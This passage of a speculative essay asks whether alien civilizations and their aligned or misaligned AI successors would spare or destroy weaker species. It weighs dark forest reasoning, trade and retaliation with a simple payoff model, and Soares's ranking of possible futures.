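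Defensive pacts have a similar limit. Members retaliate when one of them is attacked, so other nations learn to leave members alone. A planet that belongs to no pact and has nothing to offer one gets no protection from them.

The same history can also support a gloomier conclusion. Centauri Dreams quotes James Trefil and Michael Summers, who point to the more than 20 other hominid species that have disappeared and expect aliens to be no gentler than humans. Cooper is wary of this conclusion too, since humans are a single case and might not be typical. He can imagine a harsh planet where only species that cooperate survive. Baum and colleagues remark that many discussions of contact assume scenarios based on the author's own hopes and fears. Harrison's case is better than that because it rests on evidence that could have contradicted it, but that evidence only covers how states behave towards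 other states that can resist them.

### Strike first or trade?

When a careful species meets strangers, its caution could lead it to leave them alone, or to destroy them before they become dangerous.

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* contains the best-known argument for destroying other civilizations. *Alien Axiology*, a forum post that disputes the argument, gives its two axioms: survival is a species' primary goal, and populations grow exponentially. Since the galaxy is finite, civilizations must eventually compete for it. In the novel, neither side can verify the other's intentions from so far away, and a weak civilization may leap ahead in technology before anyone notices, so the safest policy is to destroy any civilization as soon as you find it.

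Newman and Sagan showed that a species that has lasted must already have limited its numbers, so the axiom about growth is doubtful for old civilizations. The worry about intentions is harder to dismiss, and a simple model shows what it depends on.

Let a civilization count everything it has as 1. If it leaves a stranger alone, there is a chance s that the stranger eventually destroys it. Otherwise it gains g from trade. If it strikes first, it removes that danger but runs a risk r that someone destroys it in return, perhaps a survivor or a third party who saw the attack. Ignoring the cost of the weapons and any concern for the victims, it does better by striking if

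1 − r > (1 − s)(1 + g)

or equivalently if

r < s − g(1 − s)

Suppose the stranger has a 5 percent chance of becoming fatal to the civilization. Without trade, striking is the better choice if the risk of retaliation is below 5 percent. If trade would add 3 percent to what the civilization has, striking is better only if the risk of retaliation is below about 2 percent. If trade would add 6 percent, striking is never worthwhile.

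Extreme caution makes a strike more likely here. A civilization that cared only about avoiding its own destruction would ignore the profits of trade and strike whenever r was smaller than s. It might still hold back if it could not estimate r, because a failed attack is also irreversible. Concern for the strangers is a much stronger restraint. If the civilization valued their survival at more than a twentieth of everything it had, it would not strike in this example even if striking were perfectly safe.

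Being peaceful may not help either. A commenter on Turchin's post imagined a species so non-violent that it is paranoid about everyone else and sabotages or exterminates them. Peaceful makers who had never met an enemy might estimate s to be very high.

*Alien Axiology* describes aliens who seem decent in every way and sign a contract not to harm humans, then kill billions of people. They explain that humans have a violent history and would one day have killed them, which would have stopped them from honouring thousands of future contracts. The post replies that a species that abuses its power over weaker ones invites a stronger species to do the same to it. Because someone stronger always exists, it concludes that restraint is the equilibrium.

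In the model, this means that r is large. That could be true, but the post asserts it without deriving it. For it to be true, a stronger civilization would have to find out about the attack, which might have happened thousands of light-years away, and decide to spare those who had shown restraint. If it followed the dark forest policy itself, it would attack others whether or not they had shown restraint.

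The argument from trade is more persuasive when both sides are strong. Soares does not expect much violence between spacefaring aliens and humans who have an aligned superintelligence, whatever the aliens want. He thinks both will have the best technology that physics allows by the time they meet, and neither will have an easy way to destroy a civilization that spans many galaxies. He expects both to get more of what they want by bargaining than by fighting a long war.

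Trade between stars would probably consist mostly of information, because goods from the nearest star would take more than four centuries to arrive at 1 percent of the speed of light. A civilization that keeps discovering things could be worth more to a trading partner alive than dead, but only if it knows something the partner does not. According to Cooper, David Brin argues that a civilization that broadcasts all its knowledge for free has nothing left to barter with.

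Young civilizations have little to sell and cannot defend themselves. Harrison and Dick cite a calculation by the astronomer Ray Norris that the average civilization may be two billion years older than ours. If that is even roughly right, humans would be far weaker than another species' AI successor, and the prospect of trade would do little to protect us.

Distance and empty space might protect us instead. Harrison and Dick report the common view that interstellar war would be extremely expensive and that a spacefaring civilization would have plenty of unoccupied land. Another of Turchin's commenters compared inhabited planets to real estate with scorpions' nests, and guessed that for every suitable planet with a technological species, there are a hundred without one. These are good reasons not to come for the land, but they don't apply to a successor that comes because it fears what we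 might become.

### Kindness that does harm

A successor with real concern for outsiders could still be dangerous. Turchin imagines morally advanced aliens who are appalled by how humans run their planet. The aliens might forcibly redistribute the world's income, or suddenly cut its population to a sustainable 500 million. Harrison and Dick worry about a milder case, in which a perfect civilization takes pity on humans, improves them and destroys whatever made them distinctive.

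Soares describes a gentler way to act on strong moral views. Suppose humans meet a civilization of ant-people who are about to wipe out a weaker species, the Fuzzies, on a planet they control. He thinks humans should protect the Fuzzies by paying the ant-people to leave them alone, because war is a wasteful way to settle a disagreement. This argument depends on the ant-people being strong enough to make war wasteful. If they were as weak as the Fuzzies, force might take fewer resources than payment.

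### Are other species' values worth anything to us?

Soares's best guess is that "most aliens are not happy to see us." He expects many to be grudging trade partners who would kill us if we were weaker, and fewer to be friendly. The grudging partners are at peace with their neighbours only because they fear retaliation. Their faithful successors would presumably honour a treaty as long as the other side could enforce it.

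Even so, he would prefer a future run by a randomly chosen alien species to one run by a misaligned AI. Evolution shaped both humans and aliens by favouring whatever survives and reproduces, so he expects their values to overlap at least a little. Both might care about their young, for instance. Developers instead train an AI to do well at tasks that seem to require intelligence. He sees no reason to expect this training to produce the same feelings, and he thinks an AI's internal design would also differ from a brain's.

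He ranks four possible futures from best to worst: one that follows what humans would want on reflection, one in which humans never build superintelligence, one that follows a random alien species' considered values, and one run by a random misaligned AI. His intuition is that value falls by a large factor at each step. He also thinks the alien future would be much better than an empty universe.

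An AI whose goal is to fill space with some simple pattern doesn't care whether anyone suffers. An alien that shares more of our concerns is more likely to care about suffering, but it might want more of it. Soares therefore expects both the best and the worst futures created by non-humans to come from conscious aliens. He says the average alien future could be worse than the average AI future. He guesses that it is better, because he thinks conscious, cruel species are fairly rare, though humans show that they can exist.

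He doubts that most alien species are conscious, and puts the odds that many are conscious at about 1 to 2 or 1 to 3. If most are not, extreme outcomes of either kind would be less common. He calls all these figures rough and unstable, and sees about a one in four chance that his views on alien consciousness contain huge mistakes.

The comparison with AI may also be out of date, because developers now train AI on enormous amounts of human writing. Hubinger would probably choose one language model's considered wishes over a typical human's. A misaligned successor trained on its makers' books might still keep many of their values. It would then resemble its makers more than Soares supposed, whether those values were good or bad.

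If he is right about the overlap, though, alignment has some value even to outsiders the makers never considered, because it makes the successor more likely to have the goals of an evolved creature. For humans, a universe of faithful alien machines would probably be better than one of unfaithful machines, although most of the faithful ones would still prefer that humans were not in our galaxies.

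### Whose values the successor keeps

The argument so far has treated a species as having one set of values. Paul Gilster, who interviewed Cooper, points out that Francis of Assisi and Joseph Goebbels belonged to the same species. He asks what we should do if we received an alien signal and, a few days later, another telling us to ignore the first.

A successor might be faithful only to the people who directed its construction. Suppose 80 percent of a species would spare a weak stranger and 20 percent would not. A successor that followed the majority would spare the stranger. If it followed one member picked at random, the chance would be 80 percent. If the race to build it made ruthless members three times as likely to end up in charge, the chance would be

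0.80 / (0.80 + 3 × 0.20) ≈ 57%

The successor is aligned with somebody in every case. A small group could also be kinder than the rest of its species, but it is hard to see why kindness would help a group win a race for power.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that preparing for advanced AI takes more than making sure it is aligned. People would also need to decide who it is aligned with. A careful species might insist on deciding this before it builds anything. But a species whose peace depends on a dictator has already settled on the dictator, and its AI successor could make that ruler's attitude to foreigners permanent.

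Reflection might widen a small group's sympathies. Soares observes that people's concern for others has widened as they gained power and knowledge, and he expects this to continue. But he attributes the trend to tendencies that humans already had. A species without those tendencies could reflect for a million years and still conclude that strangers don't matter.

### What an outsider can infer from "aligned"

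If an outsider knows that a successor is aligned, they can use its makers' history to help predict its behaviour. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of peaceful species and 20 percent of warlike ones would spare a weak stranger, and that a misaligned AI would do so 10 percent of the time, whoever built it. If the outsider thinks a successor is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, the chance that it will spare them is 35 percent if its makers were peaceful and 15 percent if they were warlike. If they know it is aligned, the chances are 60 and 20 percent. If they know it is misaligned, the chance is 10 percent in both cases.

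A successor that is aligned with its makers can be bad for outsiders. If the makers hunted other species for pleasure, for example, an outsider would be better off with a successor that had lost interest in hunting.

To predict how a faithful successor would treat other species, it would be more useful to know how its makers treated creatures that could neither hurt them nor offer them anything, such as the animals on their own planet, than how peacefully they lived with each other. Humans would do badly on this test. *Alien Axiology* sets aside the species that humans have driven to extinction, on the grounds that most of the harm was unintentional. That may be a fair reason not to call humans violent, but a faithful human successor could still harm the inhabitants of a planet it mined, even without intending to.
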